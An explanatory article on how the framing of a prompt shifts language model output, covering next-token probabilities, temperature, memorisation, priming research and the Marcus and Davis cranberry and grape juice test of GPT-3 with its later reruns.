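# How the framing of a prompt changes what a language model says

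## What a prompt does to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been interested in how much the continuation can depend on parts of a prompt that look incidental, such as its tone, its genre or a hint about where a scene takes place. These parts make up the *framing* of a prompt, as distinct from the facts or the question in it. In the best-known case, from 2020, OpenAI's model GPT-3 was given a harmless story about someone drinking a mixture of two fruit juices, and it continued the story by saying that the drinker died.

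Willison (2023) quotes an example from the journalist Benj Edwards. GPT-3 usually completes "Mary had a" with "little lamb", but it completes "In the hospital, Mary had a" with something like "baby" or "series of tests".

### How a continuation comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens match a word, often with the neighbouring space attached, while words in other languages tend to break into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model replaces each token of the prompt with a list of numbers, runs these lists through a neural network, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *uᵢ*, its probability is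 exp(*uᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over all tokens.

A language model gives probabilities for the next token based on everything before it. So "little" has a different probability after "Mary had a" than after "In the hospital, Mary had a", even though both end in the same three words.

A probability is not yet a word. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright and memorisation, stresses that the model itself outputs only the distribution, and that a separate procedure then selects a token. The program adds this token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until a special token marks the end. With the nursery rhyme, "little" joins the text, the model computes new probabilities after "Mary had a little", and "lamb" comes out far ahead. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the steps, a rule that the lecture notes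 of Stanford CS324, a university course on large language models, set out in general form:

p("little lamb" | "Mary had a") = p("little" | "Mary had a") × p("lamb" | "Mary had a little")

Early tokens therefore strongly affect what follows. If "series" is selected, the text becomes "In the hospital, Mary had a series", which makes "of" nearly certain to come next and a lamb very unlikely to appear.

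The selection procedure has a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt in the same model gives the same text every time. Above 0 it divides every score by the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and then draws a token at random from them. The figures below come from an example by Jurafsky and Martin with a vocabulary of four tokens. The words were added here to illustrate possible continuations of "In the hospital, Mary had a".

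| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baby | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| series | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| stroke | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| little | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At temperature 1, the same prompt would produce "baby" in about 44 runs out of 100 and "series" in 33, so a single output is weak evidence of how strongly framing affects the model. At temperature 0, a rewording that shifted six percentage points from "baby" to "series" would put "series" ahead, 0.39 to 0.38, and replace the entire continuation, while one that lowered a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 would not visibly change the output.

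One way to avoid this problem is to compare the probabilities themselves. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animals and groups of animals, using requests of the form "Please write a poem about a hedgehog". They then placed the same text after other prompts and recorded the probability the model gave each token. When the new prompt only reworded the request, token probabilities changed by an average of 0.010. When it presented the poem as something to rate, they changed by 0.034, about three and a half times as much. With a wider set of prompts, the ratio fell to about 1.8, because the added requests, such as one from a parent whose child wants a poem, changed the probabilities more than the plain rewording did.

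The effect was strongest at the start of a poem and shrank as the poem grew, since each new token gives the model more text besides the prompt to draw on. On the curve Marklová and colleagues fitted for their first pair of prompts, the influence of the rating prompt halves roughly every 80 tokens, though the gap did not close in two of the five models they tried. Asking for a rating changes the task as well as the framing, so the larger figure does not measure framing alone. The parent's request also had an effect, and it comes closer to isolating framing.

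### What remains of the training corpus

The probabilities come from training. Developers assemble a *training corpus*, the text from which the model learns to predict the next token, and run the model over it passage by passage. At each position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gave "little" a probability of 0.9 after "Mary had a", the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to lower the loss. Edwards guesses that GPT-3's corpus held thousands of copies of the rhyme, and training on each copy would have made "little" more probable after "Mary had a".

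After training, a language model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed, and the model no longer uses the training text. When GPT-3 receives "Mary had a", it multiplies and adds numbers rather than looking up the rhyme. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". That description is convenient for a company that trains on other people's writing, but the relative sizes of models and their training text largely support it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes.

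Morris and colleagues measured how much of those 32 gigabytes can hold stored text by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so every correct prediction has to come from storage. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 8 billion parameters would hold 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the corpus. This is an extrapolation, as the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. Text compresses well, but not by a factor of two thousand, so the weights cannot contain the whole corpus, though they can easily contain short texts such as a nursery rhyme.

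A language model has no access to its training corpus when it responds to a prompt, so the longer prompt does not literally make it draw on the medical part of the corpus, as people often say to describe the switch from lamb to baby. The description may still be shorthand for something true. It could mean that the continuation repeats a passage from a medical text, or that the model would have continued differently if its developers had left such texts out. A researcher would need quite different evidence for each claim.

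A prompt changes a language model's input and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from that input, but not its weights. The effect on the output can still be large. According to Stanford CS324, GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions, a set of questions from Google searches, when given only the question, and 41.5% when solved examples came first. Jurafsky and Martin add that examples with wrong answers can help too, which suggests that the examples mostly convey the task and the form of an answer.

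### Base models and assistant models

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a *base model*, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. A base model continues a prompt, whether or not the prompt contains an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two early failures of GPT models. After "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. Both continuations are plausible enough as text (the second could come from a list of exercises) but useless as answers.

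Most chatbots run on *assistant models*. Developers start with a base model and train it further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. They then train it on pairs of responses, so that the better one becomes more probable, and on problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting model responds to users in a fairly consistent character. An assistant model given only "Mary had a" may well finish the rhyme, but it may also reply with a question about what the user wants, because its training has made replies more probable.

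A chat model still predicts tokens. The chat program joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), markers that show who is speaking, and the user's message into a single text, which the model continues. So a prompt to a chatbot usually includes framing that the user did not write. Markers alone can push a base model some way towards behaving like a chat model. The Llama base model that Marklová and colleagues used tended not to produce poems at all until they laid out the prompt as an exchange between a user and an assistant.

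Further training does not remove the sensitivity to framing either. Three of the five models in that study were assistant models, and the rating prompts moved their probabilities more than the requests for a poem did, just as in the base models. The size of these effects may still differ a good deal between base and assistant models, so a result on GPT-3 is weak evidence about a present-day chatbot until somebody repeats the test.

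### Priming in psychology

Writers on framing effects often borrow the term *priming* from psychology, where it means that one stimulus speeds or biases the response to a later one. For example, people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". Such effects between related words are robust. Social psychologists later reported much bolder effects, in which a theme changed what people did. Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in 1996 that reading words related to old age made people walk more slowly out of the laboratory. *Priming of Social Distance?*, a paper from 2012, lists that effect at 1.06 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The paper's own experiments failed to reproduce effects from another such study, which primed people with distance. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, from 2013, reports two failed attempts to reproduce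 effects of priming people with the goal of performing well.

Research on language models adopted a more sober part of this tradition. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) borrowed structural priming, a method that tests whether a sentence makes a later sentence with the same grammatical construction easier to process or more likely. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) found that rare elements in the earlier sentence strengthen the effect in models, as they do in people.

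In language models, "priming" means that earlier text shifts later output towards its own content or form, without implying that the mechanism is the same as in humans. Psychologists explain structural priming by activation that lingers for a short time, or by slow learning that makes a construction permanently more probable. A model with fixed weights does no such lasting learning from a prompt, and lingering activation is unnecessary because the earlier text remains part of the input at every step. The failed replications in human studies do not count against priming in models, because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure the change directly.

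One idea from the psychological literature does apply to language models. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* mentions the view that a bias towards related material may be rational, because related things tend to occur close together. Related words also tend to occur close together in a corpus, so a program that learns to predict text will pick up the same bias.

The word "priming" is more useful if it covers only effects of earlier text that the task does not call for. By that standard, the baby in the hospital is not a case of priming, because a sensible human writer would drop the lamb too.

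### What is in dispute

The words "In the hospital" change the prompt in several ways at once. They put "hospital" a few tokens before the point where the next word could be "baby" or "little". They make the prompt look less like a rhyme and more like another *kind of text*, such as a story or a news report. They also keep the prompt from matching the opening of a line that the model may have stored. Any of these changes could explain the missing lamb. To separate them, a researcher needs *minimal pairs*, which are prompts that differ in only one respect, and the two Mary prompts are not such a pair.

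The other question is where the new content comes from. It may come from *retrieval*, where the model reproduces a particular stored passage exactly or nearly (without using search tools), or from *generalisation*, where the model draws on patterns across many texts to produce an output that no single text contains. "Little lamb" is a very clear case of retrieval. "Series of tests" is harder to classify, because many texts must say that some patient had a series of tests, but perhaps none of them is about a Mary.

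The output alone does not decide the matter. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having met the equation in training, and that with enough effort a user can get a model to print almost any string. They propose to ask how much better the trained model predicts a passage *x* than a reference model that stands for the general patterns of the language. In their estimate the memorised information is

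log₂ p(*x* | trained model) − log₂ p(*x* | reference model),

or zero where the reference model does better. If the trained model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives each 0.1, the passage accounts for about 32 bits in the weights. Much depends on the reference. For ordinary text Morris and colleagues used a larger model with a much larger corpus that included the first one. Such a model would presumably predict the rhyme just as well, and "little lamb" would then score close to zero, although everybody would call it retrieval. The measure suits passages peculiar to one corpus better than it suits famous lines.

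Answering one question does not answer the other. A prompt that resembles a ghost story might lead a model to recite an existing one or compose a new one, and so might a single ominous word.

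## The cranberry and grape juice test

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3's common sense. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests with GPT-3's continuations. They graded a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. The first ten tests are about a glass of cranberry juice.

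### What GPT-3 wrote

The ten tests use five prompts, which all tell the same short story in the second person. You pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of something else, which is bleach, suntan lotion, lubricant or grape juice, depending on the prompt. The drink looks OK. You try sniffing it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty. There is a fifth prompt because Marcus and Davis accidentally left out "juice" after "cranberry" in the grape juice version, and then ran a corrected one.

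Summers-Stay ran each prompt once at temperature 0 and once at the settings he preferred for his own work. His preferred settings were a temperature of 0.7, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, and a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Runs at these settings are labeled "sampled" in the table.

| Added substance | Temperature 0 | Grade | Sampled | Grade |
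|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | "You are in the hospital now." | Success | You take "a big gulp, then another", and it tastes OK. | Flawed |
| Suntan lotion | "You are in the hospital." | Success | It tastes "kind of funny", but you can't place the taste. | Flawed |
| Lubricant | "You are now in a hospital bed." | Success | "The first sip is OK." | Flawed |
| Grape juice, with "juice" missing after "cranberry" | "You are now dead." | Failure | "A few days later, you get very sick." | Failure |
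| Grape juice, corrected | "You are now dead.", followed by a moral | Failure | It tastes a little funny, but you enjoy it until your brother catches you. | Failure |

At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital with each of the three harmful substances but died with grape juice, which is harmless. Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to treat grape juice as a poison. That would explain the death, but not why bleach did less harm. In the sampled runs, nobody died. Four of the five drinkers were unharmed, including the one who drank bleach, and the one who fell ill had added grape juice.

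The difference between hospital and death may be smaller than it looks. At temperature 0, the lubricant and grape juice continuations both contain the words "You are now" and diverge only at the next word, "in" for lubricant and "dead" for grape juice. Marcus and Davis did not publish the probabilities, so "dead" may have led by a wide margin or by a single percentage point. The lack of deaths in the sampled runs is also weak evidence, because even if a third of all sampled grape juice runs ended in death, two runs would both miss it 44% of the time.

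The forgotten word is a small test of robustness, and GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" at temperature 0 both with and without it. Other prompts in the collection were much more sensitive to small changes. In one, 38 of 60 potential jurors go home, and GPT-3 had to fill in how many are left. It correctly wrote 22, but when the prompt ended with a blank space, it wrote "twelve" and then referred to the remaining forty-two. Marcus and Davis attribute this to the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens. A token usually includes the space before a word, so a blank at the end of a prompt produces a sequence that is rare in the model's training data.

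### Where the prompt ended

The juice prompts stopped at the words "So you", and GPT-3 added that you drink the mixture. The two bleach runs show this, since they start from the same text and differ from that point on, with "drink it" in one and "take a big gulp" in the other. When Davis and Marcus repeated the test on a newer model in 2022, all four juice stories continued with "decide to give it a try".

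This matters because once GPT-3 had written "drink it", the drinker had swallowed the mixture and the story had to continue with a consequence. A drinker who only decides to give it a try can still take a sip and spit it out, so these few words could explain part of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results.

Most people know the test from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a magazine article in which Marcus and Davis presented a handful of the results. The article's wording differs slightly from that of the published tests ("okay" for "OK", for example, and "you absentmindedly" for "absentmindedly, you"). It also leaves out the moral that GPT-3 added after the death in the corrected version: "If you are going to drink something, make sure you know what it is." With the moral included, the response reads less like a factual error and more like a cautionary tale.

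### How Marcus and Davis chose the items

Marcus and Davis designed their items to be difficult for language models. They then tried the items on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably. They kept no record of what they dropped. Many of the items are in the second person because this suited the game.

Of the 157 tests, 71 were successes, 70 were failures and 16 were flawed. Marcus and Davis call these numbers "essentially meaningless" and ask other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. They are right, because the list doesn't show how many successes were discarded for each failure. The 71 successes show only that AI Dungeon and plain GPT-3 often behaved differently. If the two had always given the same answers, the filter would have left only failures.

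On 2 August 2020 Nick Walton of AI Dungeon, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that the game's first continuation of any custom prompt came from GPT-2, the much weaker predecessor of GPT-3. The game did this to keep people from using it as a back door to GPT-3. Later continuations came from a version of GPT-3 with further training on text adventures, with certain tokens disabled and with only about the last 1,000 tokens of the text as input. Marcus and Davis did not record which continuations they judged. If they judged the first one, they were selecting prompts that GPT-2 got wrong.

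The juice result still stands, since GPT-3 did write that someone died of drinking two fruit juices. But the filter makes it impossible to estimate how often GPT-3 gave harmless stories such an ending. The filter may also have favoured a particular type of story, since a model trained on text adventures is perhaps more likely than most to write that drinking an unknown mixture ends badly for the player.

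### Reruns on later models

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reports trying six of the failed prompts from the magazine article on a newer version of GPT-3. He argues that larger models tend to fix the mistakes of smaller ones. By his count, the newer model got four and a half out of six right. It earned the half point for a story in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court, as in 2020, but which now adds that this would normally be inappropriate. In the juice story, the drinker decides to take a sip to find out whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice.

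Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. The objection is fair, because when a model draws its tokens at random, some prompts that failed once will succeed on the next try even if the model has not changed.

Davis and Marcus then repeated almost the whole collection, running each of 80 items once on a model called text-davinci-002 at temperature 0.7. They found 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed continuations. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which could easily be chance with so few items. Some answers had become worse. In one item, two of six frogs leave a log and three others join. GPT-3 had correctly given the total as seven in 2020, but the newer model gave five. Davis and Marcus did find that the answers had become less bizarre and the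 errors subtler.

The juice stories changed more than the overall score would suggest:

| Added substance | Continuation in 2022, after "So you decide to give it a try" | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You taste the bleach and spit it out. A warning follows that swallowing bleach can cause vomiting and even death. | Success |
| Suntan lotion | It has no effect, unless you are allergic to it. | Failure |
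| Lubricant | The drink is sweet and syrupy, and you gag and spit it out. | Success |
| Grape juice | It won't taste great, but it "will probably be fine". | Flawed |

Except for the suntan lotion, the outcomes now fit the substances. Death appears only as a possible effect of bleach. The grape juice answer got its lower grade because Davis and Marcus thought it far-fetched that a teaspoon of grape juice would spoil the taste.

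Neither rerun shows what caused the change. The 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model, whereas OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions. Many of text-davinci-002's continuations drop the story after a sentence or two and give advice, such as asking the waiter for a spoon. A model that tends to give advice is less likely to write that a character dies, even if it is no better at judging whether a drink is safe. The two reruns also used slightly different prompts, because Alexander copied the wording of the magazine article while Davis and Marcus used their original.

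The exchange ended without agreement. In a follow-up post, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus as accepting that correct answers had become more likely but not that the underlying problem had changed.

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, one user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's first post (the six from the article and nine older ones on which GPT-2 had failed) and judged every answer correct. The user first told the model that it was about to complete some prompts and should keep its answers short. This instruction was only meant to save time, but it also changed the framing by presenting each story as an exercise. There seems to be no published rerun on a model from 2025 or 2026. Today's assistant models would probably handle the original prompt, but a success would be hard to interpret because the prompt has been on the internet since 2020.

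### Published items in later training corpora

A test item becomes less useful once it is public, because later models may be trained on it. Marcus and Davis avoided this problem when they tested GPT-3 in 2020, because they wrote the juice story after OpenAI had trained the model. The training data of any later model may include the story, GPT-3's continuation and several rounds of commentary, since all of these are on public websites.

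But this might not help a model. On those websites, "You are now dead" comes directly after the story, so a model that merely memorized the passage would become more likely to say that the drinker dies. To give a better answer, the model would have to learn from the commentary that this ending was a mistake, or its developers would have to add good answers by hand. When Alexander retested the older GPT-2 prompts, he looked for signs that OpenAI had added answers by hand. He also tried similar prompts of his own, and concluded that it had not. He does not mention checking the juice story for this.

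*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) applies the same method to another well-known test, the cognitive reflection test, which consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers did not know whether the questions were in GPT-3's training data, so they added variants with different numbers. GPT-3 often made the same mistakes as people, even on the variants, so it was not simply reciting wrong answers to familiar questions.

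Rewording can also show that a success is fragile. GPT-3.5 had done well on published stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman reports that the model failed when he made small changes to these stories. One possible reason is that the original stories, or discussions of them, were in its training data. The failures alone don't prove this, since the changes may also have made the stories harder.

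A more decisive method would be to remove every trace of the test from the corpus and train the model again. A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM describes such an experiment for GPT-3 and the theory-of-mind stories, but adds that in practice it "isn't going to happen". An easier option for the juice test is to write new stories, such as one about a spoonful of pear juice in a glass of apple juice or the wrong herb in a soup, and run them on a current model. A model that passed the original but failed the new stories would probably have passed because the published test was in its training data.

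### What the tests leave open

Marcus and Davis took the death as a sign that GPT-3 has learned how words go together but not what they mean, while critics replied that the prompt reads like a story in which something is about to go wrong. The ten tests cannot settle this. They vary the substance, which gives some idea of how much it matters within an ominous story, but they all include the carelessness, the blocked nose and the thirst, so they can't show how much that framing affects the result.

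Marcus and Davis did change the framing once, outside the 157 tests. They report in their article a prompt that turns the grape juice story into a quiz. It consists of a statement that some actions have serious consequences and others are perfectly fine, the story, and two possible answers, (a) that the mixture is dangerous and (b) that it is safe. GPT-3 correctly chose (b). The quiz contains all the ominous details of the original and even the sentence "So you drink it", which GPT-3 had partly written in the original test.

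This suggests that framing matters, but it is a poor experiment. The quiz changes the task as well as the setting, because GPT-3 now has to pick one of two answers, and it would have to ignore the question to say that the drinker dies. Marcus and Davis also report no quiz about bleach. A model that always chose (b) would have got the grape juice question right, but it would also have said that drinking bleach is safe.

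It is even harder to establish whether GPT-3 was repeating something from its corpus. The corpus could not have contained Marcus and Davis's story, but it may well have contained other stories about poisoned drinks. Outsiders cannot search it because OpenAI has not published it in full. In one test in the collection, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a passage from Thomas Mann's *A Man and His Dog*, in which a dog chases a hare. At temperature 0, the model continued with a sentence of its own rather than Mann's. GPT-3 may not have stored the passage, or the English translation may never have been in its corpus. The result is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 stored stories that many websites repeat.

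### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the substance, a researcher would need four prompts. Two already exist, the ominous story with bleach and the ominous story with grape juice. The other two would tell a neutral story about each substance. For example, "as usual" could replace "absentmindedly", and a free morning with the radio on could replace the sniffing and the cold. The look of the drink, the thirst and the final "So you" would stay the same.

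The table sets out what to expect if the model follows word associations, infers the kind of text or reproduces stored text.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | Word associations | Kind of text | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ominous story, bleach | Hospital | Harm very likely, because both the story and "bleach" suggest it | Harm very likely, because the plot calls for it | Harm likely if the prompt resembles a stored poisoning story |
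| Ominous story, grape juice | Death | Harm fairly likely, because the words of the story suggest it | Harm likely, because the plot still calls for it | Harm likely only if the resemblance survives the change of substance |
| Neutral story, bleach | No test | Harm fairly likely, because "bleach" suggests it | Harm likely in a safety warning, less so in a joke | Harm likely only if another stored passage is similar |
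| Neutral story, grape juice | No test | Harm unlikely | Harm unlikely, because the text reads like an everyday scene | Harm unlikely |

If a model relied only on the substance, its continuations would harm the drinker in both bleach stories and in neither grape juice story, so the experiment would test this possibility well. It would be much less useful for distinguishing word associations from kind of text, because the two lead to almost the same predictions. To distinguish them, a researcher would need prompts that put the ominous words in a different kind of text, as the quiz did, but without also changing the task. To test for stored text, the researcher could replace most of the words with synonyms, so that the story remained just as ominous but no longer matched any particular passage.

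None of the explanations predicts that grape juice would be deadlier than bleach. With one run per prompt at temperature 0, and with "in" and "dead" competing for the same place in the sentence, this part of the result may well be an accident. A better measure would be the probability of a harmful ending in each of the four cases. If *h* is the logarithm of the odds of such an ending, the influence of the framing on the effect of the substance is

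(*h*[ominous, bleach] − *h*[ominous, grape juice]) − (*h*[neutral, bleach] − *h*[neutral, grape juice]).

A result near zero would mean that the framing and the substance contribute separately. A clearly negative result would mean that the substance matters less in an ominous story, which we would expect if the plot alone is nearly enough to make the model predict that the drinker dies.

The word "bleach" is itself ominous, so a researcher can never make a prompt that contains it fully neutral. Even a calm story in which somebody adds bleach to a drink as usual is either sinister or absurd. The researcher would also need about 60 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 30% from one of 10%. Running a single story many times would only show how the model responds to that story, so the experiment would need several dozen stories with other drinks, dishes and mishaps.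 This is a modest amount of work by current standards, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment for the juice story.

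## The view that the model follows word associations

Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had learned which words go together but lacked what Marcus, in his 2022 blog post *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, calls "cognitive models of the world", which people have. Someone with such a model knows that cranberry juice and grape juice are both harmless, and that having a cold doesn't change this. On this view, if GPT-3 had understood juice, ominous wording could not have led it to treat the drink as poison. A system that relies on associations has no such knowledge to keep its answer from changing with the wording. Carelessness, sniffing and a blocked nose presumably appear in many stories about accidental poisoning, so mentioning them makes words about illness and death more probable, whatever the drink is.

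Tasks with a right answer test this better than stories do, because irrelevant wording should not change the answer. In a story, a writer who knows that juice is harmless may still decide to kill a character.

### Misleading words before a question

Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They took about 11,000 factual statements that the larger version of BERT had completed correctly, such as "Birds can ___", and added one word followed by a question mark to the start of each. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT's first choice changed from "fly" to "talk". The table shows the results for the largest group, 7,034 facts from Wikidata.

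| Example of text before "Munich is located in ___" | How Kassner and Schütze chose the word | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Dinosaurs?" | At random | 22% |
| "Somalia?" | A correct answer to another question of the same type | 48% |
| "Prussia?" | A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly for this question | 60% |
| "Prussia?", then 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." | As above | 41% |

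A person would hardly forget where Munich is because someone said "Prussia?" 20 sentences earlier. Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT mostly matches the current text against similar sentences from its training corpus rather than recalling facts.

BERT kept 78% of its answers after a random word (first row), which limits this claim. A word was much more disruptive if it could fill the blank, and the "Prussia?" version was built from the wrong answers that BERT was most likely to give. The format is also odd, and people might read "Talk? Birds can" as a guess that the next sentence confirms. Kassner and Schütze assume that people would ignore the extra word, but they report no test on people.

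Their results on negation are harder to dismiss. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For the group of facts shown in the table, adding "not" left its first choice unchanged in 45% of cases. We would expect this from a system that has learned that "birds" and "fly" go together and is little affected by the word between them. Kassner and Schütze then trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones that followed from the same rules. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. So BERT could learn negation, but it had not done so by predicting missing words.

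Words can also help a model. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used 2,112 sets of words from a large study of human priming. Each set has a target such as "pilot", a related word ("airplane") and an unrelated one ("table"). They placed one of the two words before a sentence with a blank, such as "I want to become a ___", and measured

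log₂ *p*(target | related word, sentence) − log₂ *p*(target | unrelated word, sentence).

A value of 1 means that the target is twice as probable after the related word. BERT showed clear priming when the sentence gave few clues about the target, and the priming was strongest with "the last word of this sentence is ___". Synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category had the largest effects with that sentence.

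Priming weakened, and often reversed, as sentences narrowed down the missing word more. When "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" followed the word "meteorite", BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78. When it followed "pork", BERT's first choice was "eggs" at 0.20, and "bacon" was not among the top five. If BERT only added up associations, "pork" should have made "bacon" more likely. Misra and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on single words when the rest of the sentence offers little information, and they note that priming in people is also more limited in sentences that strongly suggest a particular word. The juice story leaves its ending fairly open, so single words may have had more influence there than they would on a question about capitals.

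### Frequent words, irrelevant instructions and copied code

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, a much larger model than BERT, also favored certain words regardless of the question. When asked to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a class more often if the class's name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

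GPT-3 also repeated answers from the prompt. When four solved examples came before a factual question, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time. Answers near the end of the prompt had the most influence. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Changing the order of four examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

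These biases may be less of a problem than they seem for the view that GPT-3 understood the reviews, because Zhao and colleagues could remove much of the error with simple arithmetic. When they replaced the review with "N/A", GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the review now counts as negative.

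The correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For one prompt, requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 for "Positive" would have made 94% of the answers correct. This means GPT-3 had distinguished good reviews from bad ones quite well, but its preference for certain words had shifted the probabilities toward "Positive". This doesn't prove that it understood the reviews, since it could have relied on associations between words such as "subpar" and "negative". But it shows that a model can be heavily biased by wording and still respond to the content.

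In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether instructions matter by asking models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates. Some gave proper instructions, some asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, and some contained an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes for too long. Models given solved examples, including the largest GPT-3, learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with proper instructions.

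Misleading instructions lowered performance more. Webson and Pavlick report that each model did better with proper instructions than with at least one of two kinds of misleading ones, although GPT-3 showed no practical difference when given 16 examples. Without examples, most models did little better than chance. Only T0++, which had been trained on a particularly wide range of instructions, produced significantly different results between all the kinds of template.

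This supports only half of the association view. It suggests that the models did not understand the instructions as a person would, but it doesn't show that irrelevant words affected their answers. If word associations had determined those answers, a remark about fish stock should have changed them, but it made no practical difference. The solved examples probably conveyed the task so well that the models did not need the instructions.

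Irrelevant text did much more harm in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022). Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, solved 32.9% of 164 programming problems. Jones and Steinhardt then inserted an unrelated function before each problem, with a single useless line as its body, such as a command to print "Hello world". Accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and Codex copied the line into its own solution 81% of the time on average.

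Another experiment was modeled on anchoring, the human tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. The inserted function was similar to the right solution but contained an error. Codex often adopted part of the faulty function without copying all of it. The first line of the function's loop, for example, appeared in 32% to 61% of solutions when the prompt also supplied at least one line of the correct program. Between 3% and 11% of all outputs were correct programs that used this loop. Jones and Steinhardt also report that GPT-3 moves its predictions towards anchors and changes its responses predictably when a question is framed differently.

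Code is a special case, though, because if one function in a file is an unfinished stub, the next may well be a stub too. Copying the useless line is a bad way to solve the problem, but it may be a reasonable prediction of how such a file continues.

### Raised probabilities for any earlier word

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found an effect they call *contextual entrainment*, which occurs even when the words involved are unrelated. They put a sentence or a single random word before a factual question and compared the token probabilities with those for the question alone. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, tokens from the added text became more probable. For example, adding the word "Promotion" made it a more likely answer to the question of what color mangoes are on the inside.

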